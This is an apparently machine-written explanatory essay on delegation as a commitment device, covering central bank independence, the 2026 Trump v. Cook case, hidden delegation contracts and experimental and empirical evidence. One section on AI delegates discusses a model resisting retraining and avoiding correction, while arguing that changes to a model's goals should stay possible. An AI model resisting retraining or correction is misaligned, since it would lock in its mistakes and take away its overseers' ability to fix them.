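Walsh's contract, for example, makes the central banker pay the government a penalty for inflation. Once firms and workers have agreed on wages, the government would do better to waive the penalty. In a year without shocks, the waiver would lower society's loss from 1 to 1/2, the same gain that a government with no central banker would get by breaking its own promise of zero inflation. If people foresee the waiver, they expect inflation of 1 and the loss is 2, the same as without a contract.

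The same thing can happen to Rogoff's conservative banker. In the earlier example, the best banker chooses inflation of 0.5 in a year without shocks. The government would prefer 0.75 at that point, which would lower society's loss from 1.25 to 1.125. After a shock of −1.5, the banker chooses 1 and the government would prefer 1.5, which would lower the loss from 5 to 4.5. The government's gain from stepping in is four times as large after the shock. A stricter banker would give the government more reason to step in, because the banker's choice would be further from the government's.

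McCallum concluded that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the problem. Treated as a single body, the government and the bank have the same temptation as before. In its strongest form, the objection is that a government that can't keep a promise of low inflation can't keep a promise to leave the banker alone either. If it can keep the second promise, through a law or its reputation, for example, it could keep the first the same way and would not need the banker.

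Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, argued in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004) that the objection also applies to fixed rules, because a government can abandon a rule just as it can fire a central banker or rewrite a contract. Private people can rely on each other's contracts because an outside court can enforce them, but a society has nobody outside it to enforce its collective decisions. A few weeks before King presented the paper, European finance ministers had suspended proceedings against France and Germany under the European Union's budget deficit rules.

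### Whether a central bank needs a device

McCallum also denied that a central bank without a commitment device must produce too much inflation. A bank chooses its average inflation rate separately from its response to shocks, so it can respond fully to every shock while keeping average inflation at zero. In the earlier example, it would do this by voluntarily following the ideal rule every year. McCallum therefore saw no necessary trade-off between flexibility and commitment.

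Choosing zero inflation while people still expected inflation of 1 would double that year's loss. But if people believed the bank from then on, lower losses in the next two years would make up for it.

Once people expected zero inflation, the bank would still be tempted to surprise them, but in McCallum's account it simply resists. King finds this attractive but objects that it does not explain why some countries manage it and others don't. He also cites Svensson, who knew of no model in which "just do it" was an equilibrium, a policy the bank would have no reason to depart from. Barro and Gordon's model of reputation comes close, but in that model the bank keeps its promise because people would otherwise stop trusting it.

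McCallum nevertheless supports independent central banks. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) explains that lower interest rates start to raise output and employment within two or three months but raise inflation only after a year or two. An impatient policymaker therefore gives too little weight to the later inflation. McCallum wants the decision to be made by people who can consider the whole future and who follow a rule that responds to output as well as inflation.

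Rogoff also suggested choosing a patient banker. But McCallum's objection applies here, because impatient politicians could take the decision back. He was writing against proposals in Congress to have politicians appoint the heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks, or to stop those officials from voting on monetary policy.

### A delegate who can respond to new information

Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, accepts McCallum's premise that a promise to delegate is as easy to break as any other, and asks whether delegation can still help. In the model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project, such as developing a new technology. Once the work is done, the government would rather not pay. It can write the promise into law at some cost, and repealing the law would cost the same amount. The firm therefore believes the promise only if the payment is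 no larger than the cost of repeal.

Suppose each unit of payment raises the firm's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and a payment of T leads the firm to put in effort worth T²/40, which the government counts as a cost to society. If the finished project is worth 50, the government does best to promise 10 and pass a law that costs 10. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × (50 − 10) − 2.5 − 10 = 7.5.

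Handing the payment decision to an official makes no difference in this case. An official who wanted to encourage the firm would pay more than 10, but the government would then find it cheaper to overrule the official. So McCallum is right if the best policy is known in advance and never changes.

Now suppose the project is equally likely to be worth 18 or 82. The firm finds out which before it starts work, but the law cannot set a different payment for each case. A fixed payment of 10 is still the best the law can offer, and the expected benefit is still 7.5. An official who can judge the project's value does better:

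| Who sets the payment | Cost of the law | Payment if the project is worth 18 | Payment if the project is worth 82 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| An official | 14 | 6 | 14 | 8.7 |

Because the official won't overpay for a poor project, a stronger law becomes worth its cost, though any given law is no harder to repeal. With the stronger law, the firm can count on a larger payment for a good project. The government would gain from employing the official as long as doing so cost less than 1.2.

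Perino's argument depends on the official using judgment, because an official who ignored new information would do no better than a fixed law. Perino also assumes that the official will still want to reward the firm after the work is done. The best official in this model has the preferences that the government had at the start, and so is more like an AI successor with frozen weights than like Rogoff's banker.

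### Why some revocability can be better than none

Perino names a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann as the closest to his own. In Lohmann's model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule or dismiss the banker at a fixed loss to itself. The banker is free to act in ordinary times but has to take the government's wishes into account in a crisis.

To see why this helps, suppose the shocks in the earlier example were different. Nine years in ten are ordinary, with a small favourable shock of 0.5, and one in ten is a crisis year, with a shock of −4.5. The banker cares only about inflation and would always choose zero inflation if nobody could interfere.

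Suppose the government loses 0.3 whenever it overrules the banker. In ordinary years it leaves the banker alone, because it would gain only about 0.28 by stepping in. In a crisis it would gain about 16.5 if inflation stayed at zero. The banker knows this and lets inflation rise to about 2.5, which is just enough that overruling is not worth the 0.3 loss, so the government never does it.

| Cost of overruling the banker | Inflation in ordinary years | Inflation in a crisis | Society's expected loss |
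|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.80 | 2.43 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.49 | 2.19 |
| Too high for the government ever to pay | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| The ideal rule, for comparison | −0.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

If the government can overrule the banker without penalty, it sets policy by its own preferences and the inflation bias returns in full. If overruling is impossible, the banker does nothing to protect output in a crisis. A penalty of 0.3 for overruling gives a result close to the ideal rule. It also leaves society with a smaller loss than the 2.49 under the best banker whom nobody can overrule, whose b would be about 0.43.

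The example works well because its crises are rare and severe, so a single cost of stepping in can separate them from ordinary years. It also requires that the government can't lower that cost when it wants to step in, and McCallum could fairly ask what prevents it from doing so.

### What makes the arrangement hard to change

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that Western democracies have political institutions that slow, discourage or prevent changes to a delegation arrangement. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. A government that wanted to end the bank's independence would need the other member states to agree to change the European treaties.

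A delay in taking the decision back can remove the temptation to do so. King cites a 1999 argument by Persson and Tabellini that a promise of low inflation can be credible if cancelling the central banker's contract takes longer than wage agreements last. By the time the government regained control, firms and workers would have signed new agreements that allowed for higher inflation, so the government would get the inflation without any extra output.

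This is also a reason to protect the delegate instead of the policy. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay for new policy rules would slow the response to a crisis, but a two-year delay for changes to the central bank's powers would still let the bank respond the same day.

Perino reports that Moser (1999) and Keefer and Stasavage (2003) found that delegation improves commitment when several parties with different interests can each veto a change. Perino also cites Jensen (1997), who found that when commitment rests on reputation, delegation has no effect unless overriding the delegate hurts the principal more than breaking an ordinary promise would.

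These protections depend on continued political support. King argues that a really bad government will take back its discretion, and that an institution lasts only if people broadly agree on its purpose. He cites a survey in which 90 per cent of Germans born before 1940 called controlling inflation one of the most important tasks of economic policy, compared with 51 per cent of those born from 1950 onwards. In *Central bank independence in Latin America*, Bodea and Garriga (2022) propose that governments challenge their central banks more strongly when the two sides' preferences diverge, and less strongly when the procedures for changing the arrangement are more demanding.

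A government can also wait for a vacancy and appoint someone more compliant. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied the many countries that have strengthened their central banks' independence since the 1980s. Appointments of governors became more political over this period, particularly after countries passed laws meant to protect the banks from interference. Political appointments were also associated with less independence in practice. This is what McCallum's objection would predict, although it doesn't prove that the laws caused the change.

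### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

In the United States, the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump became the first president in the bank's 111-year history to try to fire a governor, Lisa Cook. He cited an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before she took office. She denies it and argues that Trump wants to force the bank to reduce borrowing costs.

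In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices left in place an order that keeps Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in her post while her case proceeds. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that cause must meet a "substantial threshold". The president must explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to respond before deciding. The majority also held that the restriction on removal is constitutional, which the government had not disputed.

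The justices did not decide whether Cook had done what Trump alleged, or whether it would be sufficient cause. They rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is sufficient cause, and Cook's view that only a few faults listed in other laws count, but they did not settle exactly what cause means. They also said that the president could try again if he followed the proper procedure.

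On the same day, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to a general rule that presidents can remove high-level executive officers at will. The Court left open whether some other officials, such as Tax Court judges, might also be protected.

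Trump has since tried again to dismiss Cook. The White House set up a three-member committee, including Trump's top economic adviser and his choice for labour secretary, to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss her. Cook's lawyers said on 17 November that she would not appear at the committee's hearing, and called the committee a front for a decision Trump had already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Both sides have asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, as Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reports.

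The case suggests that McCallum was wrong to treat the government as a single body, at least in the United States. Congress made the commitment, the president wants to escape it, and judges who answer to neither have so far enforced it. But Congress could still repeal the protection, and Roberts wrote that any change must come from Congress. His opinion also describes how an earlier central bank, the Second Bank of the United States, lost its charter after President Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832. Because the charter had an end date, one opponent with a veto was enough to end the bank's powers. A president who wanted to remove the governors' protection today would need both houses of Congress to pass a new law.

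Roberts also argued that the threat of dismissal could influence governors even if none were ever dismissed. A governor who knew that any past misstep could serve as a pretext would consider this when deciding "what to say and how to vote". Lohmann's banker also gives way under the threat of being overruled, but only in a crisis, when society wants that. If dismissal were easy, governors might give way in ordinary years too, as the banker does in the example when the penalty for overruling is only 0.1.

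Only a one-vote majority of the Court supported the protection, and on the same day the Court removed another that had lasted 91 years. A president would also have to replace several people to control interest rates, because the other governors and the heads of the regional banks vote on rates too.

### Retraining a model and rewriting a prompt

An AI delegate is usually much easier to overrule than a central banker. A user can rewrite its instructions in seconds, and the developer can retrain the model. Instructions that the user can change without penalty do not commit the user to anything. If Schelling's house buyer told an AI agent never to pay more than $16,000, the seller could hold out for $19,000 and expect the buyer to raise the limit.

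The buyer could fix this by making the instructions impossible to change, but might then regret it. Suppose the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer if it is sound. One time in four, the buyer learns after giving the instructions that it is worthless, and the agent, which has no instructions about this, would buy it anyway for $16,000. The buyer could instead agree in advance to pay a third party $5,000 for any change to the instructions. If the seller knows which arrangement is in force, the results are:

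| Arrangement | Buyer's gain if the house is sound | Buyer's gain if it is worthless | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer can change the instructions for free | $1,000 | 0 | $750 |
| Nobody can change the instructions | $4,000 | −$16,000 | −$1,000 |
| The buyer can change them for $5,000 | $4,000 | −$5,000 | $1,750 |

The fee works like the cost of overruling in Lohmann's model. It is worth paying to avoid a worthless house, but not to raise the limit on a sound one, which could gain the buyer at most $4,000. A delay could also work if the negotiation had to end before new instructions took effect, but then the buyer couldn't correct a mistake in time.

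Private users can commit more easily than governments because they can sign a contract with a third party that a court will enforce. But the contract has to cover the purchase as well as the agent's instructions. Otherwise the buyer could switch off the agent and phone the seller, or start another agent with a higher limit. This would be true even if nobody could change the model's goals, because the principal could still stop using it.

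The developer's power to retrain the model is harder to restrict, because the developer controls the model. The developer could give outside organisations a veto over certain changes, or announce changes well in advance so that people who rely on the old behaviour have time to adjust. With either method, people could still correct the model if enough of them agreed.

A model that resisted retraining would keep its promises without outside enforcement, but it would also preserve its mistakes. If it avoided correction, like the rock-collecting agent that Everitt and colleagues described, the principal could not fix an error even with great effort.

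King argues that a society would not want to bind its successors to a monetary policy even if it could, because it would be refusing in advance to learn from experience. His example is George Mason, who helped draft the US Constitution. Mason had a "mortal hatred" of paper money but would not forbid Congress to issue it, because he could not foresee every emergency. King's solution is to set out the central bank's purpose in a law that is hard to change, but let the bank make decisions and learn as it goes. An AI developer has a similar reason to make changes to a model's goals slow or difficult but still possible, especially if the developer is unsure which goals training has produced.

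## Can the other side see what the delegate wants?

A delegate whom nobody can dismiss may still fail to influence other people, because they may not know what the delegate wants. In the earlier example of two firms, a manager who cared only about sales helped the owner because the rival saw the contract and cut its output. If the rival can't see the contract, it keeps producing 4 units. The owner then doesn't hire the manager, because doing so would reduce the owner's profit from 16 to 13.75.

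If the rival cut its output to 3 because it merely suspected that the owner had hired such a manager, the owner could secretly tell the manager to maximise profit. The manager would then produce 4.5 units instead of 6, and the owner would earn 20.25 instead of 18. Whatever the rival produces, the owner's best hidden contract rewards profit alone. The rival can work this out, so it produces 4, and each firm earns 16, as if there were no managers.

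### Katz's result

Katz (1991) proved a general version of this in *Game-Playing Agents*. When contracts are hidden, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. The two-firm game has only one Nash equilibrium outcome, so hidden delegation doesn't change the outcome. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that this casts doubt on the practical relevance of models like Fershtman and Judd's, since outsiders usually can't see other people's contracts.

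Katz assumes everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects that these conditions usually fail, and that a hidden contract may then commit the agent after all. For example, an owner who can't tell how hard a salesperson works may pay commission on sales simply to encourage effort. Even without seeing the contract, a rival who knows that this is common can expect the salesperson to compete hard. The owner has little reason to drop the commission in secret, because the salesperson would then work less hard.

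### Threats that the delegate never has to carry out

Koçkesen and Ok found that a hidden contract can also work when one side moves first and the other responds. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who decides without a delegate would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

Now suppose the responder can hire a delegate, and the proposer can see the delegate but not the contract. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while a weak one pays the delegate for accepting either offer. Offering $5 leaves the proposer with $1 under either contract. Offering $1 leaves the proposer with $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the contract is tough, offering $1 also earns the proposer $1 on average,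 so the proposer offers $5 if the chance is higher than that.

The responder has no reason to secretly replace the tough contract, because the proposer offers $5 and the delegate accepts without ever having to carry out the threat to refuse $1. By contrast, the sales-seeking manager actually produces more than is best for the owner, which gives the owner a reason to change the contract.

This does not contradict Katz. Without a delegate, an offer of $5 is already a Nash equilibrium outcome, because a proposer who believed the responder's threat would make that offer. But the proposer has no reason to believe the threat. A hidden delegate can't create new Nash equilibrium outcomes, but it can move people from one to another.

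There is also an equilibrium in which the proposer assumes that any delegate has a weak contract and offers $1, so the responder doesn't hire one. Koçkesen and Ok consider this unreasonable because hiring costs money and the responder would gain nothing by paying someone to accept $1. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. They proved that if proposers reason this way and hiring is cheap enough, the responder always hires a delegate. In the example, the delegate's wage and the cost of the contract must total less than $4. But a proposer might instead take the unexpected hiring for a mistake, and Koçkesen and Ok note that an earlier experiment found only mixed evidence that people reason the way their argument requires.

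A firm can use a hidden contract in the same way if it chooses its output after its rival. In the two-firm example, the second firm to move earns only 9 without a delegate. Suppose its owner hires a manager whose contract pays only for producing 4.5 units if the first firm produces 3, and for flooding the market with 12 units if the first firm produces anything else. If the first firm expects this, it will produce 3 and earn 13.5, because it can't make a profit at any other output. The second firm's owner then earns 20.25. The owner gains nothing by secretly changing the contract, because 4.5 units is the best response to 3. The first firm gains nothing from a hidden delegate, because it already earns 18, the most it can earn when the second firm's owner responds in person.

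Koçkesen and Ok let only one side delegate. In *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007), Koçkesen studied games in which the two sides take turns moving and both can sign hidden contracts with their delegates. These contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other does. Some of those outcomes are better for both sides than they would get without delegates, so hidden contracts can help people cooperate as well as gain an advantage.

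### Changing the contract later

The argument so far assumes that the responder can't change the contract once the offer arrives. Suppose the contract pays the delegate $0.50 for refusing $1. When the proposer offers $1, the responder could promise the delegate $0.60 to accept it. Compared with refusing, the delegate would gain $0.10 and the responder $0.90. A proposer who foresees this will offer $1, even if everyone saw the original contract. Koçkesen and Ok accept that if the principal and the delegate have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost, a contract doesn't commit the principal, whether it is visible or hidden.

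A renegotiation cost can restore the commitment. In the example, the responder and the delegate together gain $1 from accepting the low offer, so they won't renegotiate if a new contract costs at least $1.

A contract may also survive because one party knows something that the other does not. Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, illustrate this with a firm considering entering a market. The entrant gains 2 if the established firm lets it in and loses 1 if the established firm fights. Only the established firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Suppose fighting would cost it 1 if they are low and 3 if they are high. It would then let the entrant in either way, unless a contract gave it a reason to fight.

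Like Schelling's house buyer, the established firm can promise to pay a third party if it gives way to the newcomer. If nobody could change the contract, a payment of more than 3 would make the firm fight in either case, and the newcomer would stay out. But if the contract can be renegotiated, a high-cost firm would offer the third party 1.5 to cancel the larger payment. The third party would agree, since it gets nothing if the firm fights.

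A payment of 2 is more durable. A low-cost firm would rather fight than pay it, while a high-cost firm would rather pay. A low-cost firm would like the payment cut to less than 1 so that it could give way too. But a high-cost firm would make the same request to save money, and the third party can't tell which kind of firm is asking. It will refuse if it thinks the request probably comes from a high-cost firm. The newcomer then expects a fight only if costs are low, and stays out if the chance of low costs is more than two-thirds. In *Commitment without reputation* (2015), the same two economists show that such contracts can also work when hidden, although the need to survive renegotiation limits what they can achieve.

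Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, found that a principal can also make hidden or renegotiable contracts credible by dividing a decision among several agent firms with separate owners. Each agent must then consider that the principal might renegotiate with the others, which limits the contracts it will accept. In their model, this works only with multiple agents that are separately owned.

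### When the other side may see part of the truth

Contracts are often only partly visible. A rival may hear about a manager's bonus from a former employee, for example. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found that delegation can be useful even if it is unobserved and the principals could act for themselves. How useful it is depends partly on how likely the other side is to observe it, whether the game is repeated, and whether the principal ties the delegate's pay to results or tells the delegate exactly what to do. Repetition could help because a proposer who has seen a delegate refuse $1 has a reason to offer more next time.

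In the $6 example, the worst case for the responder is that a proposer who can't see the contract always offers $1. A responder with a tough delegate then gets $5 if the proposer sees the contract and nothing otherwise, before the cost of hiring. Without a delegate the responder gets $1, so the delegate is worth having if the chance that the proposer sees the contract is more than one in five and hiring costs little.

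In the two-firm example, any chance at all is enough to make some change to the manager's contract worthwhile. Suppose that only one owner can hire a manager, that the manager knows whether the rival has seen the contract, and that a rival who hasn't seen it guesses its terms correctly. The results are:

| Chance that the rival sees the contract | Owner's best weight on profit | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
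| 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 per cent | 0.91 | 16.3 |
| 50 per cent | 0.53 | 17.4 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 18 |

If the owner lowers the weight from 1 to 0.91, the manager produces slightly too much, and the owner loses about 0.02 if the rival doesn't see the contract. If the rival sees it, the rival cuts its output and the owner gains about 0.34. The change is therefore worth making even if the rival sees the contract only one time in ten. A sales-seeking manager would be too extreme at those odds.

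Economists who study how preferences evolve have reached similar conclusions. In their models, people don't choose a delegate but are born with or acquire preferences, which may differ from what benefits them. The preferences that spread are those that bring the best results. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) found that only efficient outcomes are stable when people can see each other's preferences. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so a disposition to act against one's own interest brings no strategic advantage. These results mostly still hold when people can almost always or almost never see each other's preferences, but even a tiny chance of seeing them may destabilize some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are completely hidden.

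The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can benefit its owner if other people can partly recognise it, for example because honest people tend to blush when they lie. Suppose someone who works alone earns 1. With an honest partner, both earn 3, but a dishonest partner earns 5 and the other loses 1. If nobody can tell the two kinds of partner apart, a dishonest one earns at least as much as an honest one. Now suppose people judge correctly three times in four and work only with partners who seem honest. An honest partner then earns 2.5 on average and a dishonest one earns 2. Honesty earns more as long as people judge correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

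Dishonest people have a reason to imitate the signs of honesty, which would make these judgements less accurate. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) models people who can deceive others about what they want. Under some mild assumptions, an efficient outcome in the model is stable only if the effective burden of deception is greater than what someone could gain by departing from that outcome alone. A principal who wants to show what a delegate will do has a similar problem if a rival could easily fake the same evidence.

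### Experiments on bargaining

In these models, people predict each other's responses correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Laboratory experiments test how real people behave in the same roles. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used a bargaining game in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether they had to delegate or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because the proposers did not use their delegates to commit themselves. They may have got more because responders were less willing to punish a low offer when refusing it would also harm the delegate.

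In the experiment, hidden delegation by the responder had the opposite effect from the one in Koçkesen and Ok's example. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer, and the responder's share fell. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment did not test their theory, partly because it allowed different contracts. But it does show that a proposer who sees a delegate may conclude that the responder's side has become weaker, while their argument requires the proposer to conclude that it has become stronger.

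The other side may not even know who is making the decision. In *Lying about Delegation*, an experiment with a similar game, proposers could send a message saying whether they had delegated, but the responder could not verify it. A proposer could therefore choose the division and blame a delegate. Koçkesen and Ok's argument would not work here, because it requires the other side to know that it is facing a delegate.

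### Experiments on competing firms

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the case that should most favour the theory, in which everyone sees the contracts. They recruited 72 students in Berlin and divided them equally among three versions of a market with two firms. Each firm had an owner and a manager, who stayed together for 15 "years". At the start of each year, the owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. After both choices were announced, the managers set their outputs.

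In theory, every owner should have chosen the bonus. Few did, and the main reason was the way managers behaved when their contracts differed:

| Version of the market | Share of owners' choices that included the bonus | Output of the manager without a bonus when the rival had one | Output of the manager with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 100 per cent | 16 | 28 |
| Same rival throughout, four output decisions a year | 17.8 per cent | 23.0 | 24.3 |
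| New rival each year, four output decisions a year | 16.1 per cent | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival each year, one output decision a year | 26.7 per cent | 20.6 | 26.3 |

Two managers without bonuses were predicted to produce 20 units each, and a manager whose rival had a bonus was predicted to cut output from 20 to 16. Instead, managers facing a rival with a bonus produced more than 20 on average, and managers with the bonus were less aggressive than predicted. In the first version, an owner who alone offered the bonus was predicted to earn about 450 but earned 293 on average. When neither owner offered it, each earned a little over 400, so owners were right to avoid the bonus given how managers behaved. In the second version, no owner chose it in the last five years.

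Huck and colleagues suggest that managers in the weaker position accepted lower earnings to avoid falling far behind their rivals. If so, a contract may fail because the other side sees it and resents it. They also suggest that the theory's predictions might be more accurate if one firm had lower costs, because people would then expect some inequality.

Later experiments have supported the theory more. *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports a 2016 finding by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues that principals did make their agents more aggressive, by paying them less when competitors earned more. Potters and Yang then ran an experiment with 180 people in Tilburg. Each principal chose a weight between 0 and 2 that set how much the agent cared about the two principals' earnings. A weight of 1 gave the agent the principal's own interests, a higher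 weight made the agent want the other principal to earn less, and a lower weight made the agent care about both principals' earnings. Both principals and both agents saw the weights before the agents acted.

In one version of the game, an agent did best to retreat when the other became more aggressive, as firms do when they compete on quantity. Theory predicted a weight of 1.4, and the average was 1.38. In the other version, agents did best to match each other's restraint, as firms do when they compete on price. Theory predicted a cooperative weight of 0.6, but the average was 1.19, and about 60 per cent of choices were above 1. Agents in that version were already more cooperative than their incentives warranted, so principals had little reason to encourage cooperation. As in Berlin, the principals seem to have responded sensibly to how agents behaved, even when the theory had mispredicted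 it.

Owners in the Berlin experiment had only two contracts to choose from and could reward sales, whereas principals in the Tilburg experiment could choose any weight in the range and made their agents care about the other principal's earnings. It isn't clear which difference mattered most. Both experiments used visible contracts, so neither tested what happens when rivals can't see them.

Potters and Yang describe a 2018 study by Bloomfield of how companies pay their executives. In industries where firms compete on quantity, companies tied pay to revenue more often when they had fewer competitors, as Fershtman and Judd's model predicts. This pattern appeared only after a new rule required companies to disclose executive pay, and it did not appear in industries where firms compete on price. The data can't rule out every other explanation, since pay may affect how firms compete as well as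 respond to it. But the timing fits Katz's argument that a company gains little from giving its executives aggressive incentives until its rivals can see them.

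## What the record of central banks shows

Many governments have made their central banks more independent since the 1980s, so economists can compare the case for delegation with what happened to prices and output. Rogoff's model predicts that if two countries face similar shocks, the one with the more conservative central banker should have lower and steadier inflation but less steady output. Average output should be the same in both.

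In the earlier example, with λ and k equal to 1 and shocks with a variance of 3.375, the model gives these results:

| Delegate's weight on output (b) | Average inflation | Variance of inflation | Average output | Variance of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (society's own) | 1 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.38 |

Nobody can observe how much weight a central banker puts on output, so economists have mostly compared central bank laws. But a law that makes a bank independent could lower inflation in several ways. It might put someone in charge who dislikes inflation more than society does, as Rogoff proposed. It might stop politicians from pushing for a boom before an election, which would help even if the banker disliked inflation no more than society does. Or it might come with a published target, which people can use to predict inflation and judge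 the bank's results. Low inflation under an independent bank supports Rogoff's argument only if the banker's preferences helped to cause it.

### The early comparisons

In 1991 the economists Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini published an index of central bank independence in industrial countries. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), by Debelle and Fischer, explains that the index gives a country points for provisions in its laws. Some concern political independence, such as how the governor and board are appointed and whether the bank has a duty to pursue monetary stability. Others concern economic independence, such as whether the bank must finance the government and whether it sets its own interest rates. Countries with higher scores had lower inflation and did not grow more slowly.

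*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its inflation figures cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. But Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected the average level or variability of growth or unemployment.

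A 1992 study by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti also covered developing countries. Joachim Nagel (2026), the president of Germany's central bank, says in his speech *Central bank independence* that the study linked legal independence to lower inflation in advanced economies but not in developing ones. Cukierman and colleagues explain that a bank's actual independence also depends on informal arrangements with the government, the quality of its research department and the personalities of its leaders. When they measured independence by how often the governor changed, they found the link with inflation in developing countries too. However, governors may lose their jobs because inflation is high, so frequent changes could be a result of inflation as well as a cause.

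These studies test whether independent central banks have lower inflation, but not why. Debelle and Fischer point out that most indices of independence partly measure how close the law comes to making price stability the bank's only goal. The correlation with low inflation is therefore almost true by definition, except that banks do not always follow the law.

### The missing cost in output

Grilli and his co-authors called central bank independence a "free lunch" because it seemed to lower inflation without drawbacks. Rogoff's model, however, predicts a trade-off between stable inflation and stable output. Debelle and Fischer found the opposite pattern in data from 1960 to 1992. Countries with more variable inflation also tended to have more variable growth, though the result is not statistically significant when Greece is excluded.

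This pattern does not refute Rogoff, because countries do not all face the same shocks. Debelle and Fischer suspect that countries with independent banks also have more disciplined governments, which cause fewer shocks of their own. Rogoff's model suggests another reason, since the best banker is more conservative where shocks are smaller. Suppose two countries, both with λ and k equal to 1, each appoint the banker who is best for them:

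| Variance of the shocks | Best b | Average inflation | Variance of inflation | Variance of output | Variance of output if b were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.94 | 5.22 | 4.00 |

The country with the more conservative banker has lower inflation and much steadier output, so comparing the two countries would suggest that a conservative banker doesn't make output less stable. But output in both countries varies more than it would under a banker who gave inflation the same weight as society does. If governments followed Rogoff's advice, the early studies could have found lower inflation with no loss of output stability, even though his model was right.

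A comparison of two countries with similar average growth fits his prediction better. Debelle and Fischer give these quarterly figures for 1960 to 1992:

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation (per cent) | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Variance of inflation | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Average growth (per cent) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Variance of growth | 0.88 | 1.42 |

Germany had lower and steadier inflation than the United States but less steady growth, as one would expect if the Bundesbank was more conservative than the Federal Reserve. But the two countries also differed in many other ways. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Robert Hall also noted that the two banks were only one point apart on the index.

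Debelle and Fischer then asked whether the Bundesbank's reputation let it reduce inflation with less lost output. If people believe that a central bank will bring inflation down, they should agree to smaller wage increases, and the bank should not need a deep recession. The usual measure is the sacrifice ratio, the output lost, as a percentage of GDP, for each percentage point fall in inflation. In the early 1980s it was 3.56 in Germany and 1.83 in the United States. Two earlier German episodes had ratios of 2.56 and 2.64, and three other American ones ranged from 2.39 to 2.98, so most of the gap comes from the 1980s.

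Germany started that decade with inflation of about 6 per cent, against 12 per cent in the United States, and inflation may be harder to reduce when it is already low. But Debelle and Fischer also found that countries with more independent banks generally lost more output in recessions, even after allowing for the initial inflation rate and some features of the labour market. They concluded that independent banks "have to prove their toughness repeatedly, by being tough".

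This is evidence against the idea that people adjust their expectations as soon as a government appoints a strict banker. In Rogoff's model, wage setters know the banker's preferences before they agree on wages. German wage setters may instead have had to infer the Bundesbank's preferences from its actions. But the deeper recessions are consistent with Rogoff's prediction about output, and Hall considered them in line with standard theory.

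### Whether independence lowers inflation

Something else might cause both central bank independence and low inflation. Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in the 1990s that the financial sector's opposition to inflation explained why some countries had independent central banks. As Nagel describes the argument, a central bank needs political and public support to keep prices stable, which a law cannot create. Debelle and Fischer cite research attributing Germany's low inflation at least as much to its system of wage bargaining as to the Bundesbank. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) shows that between 2000 and 2023, inflation was lower in countries with more effective governments.

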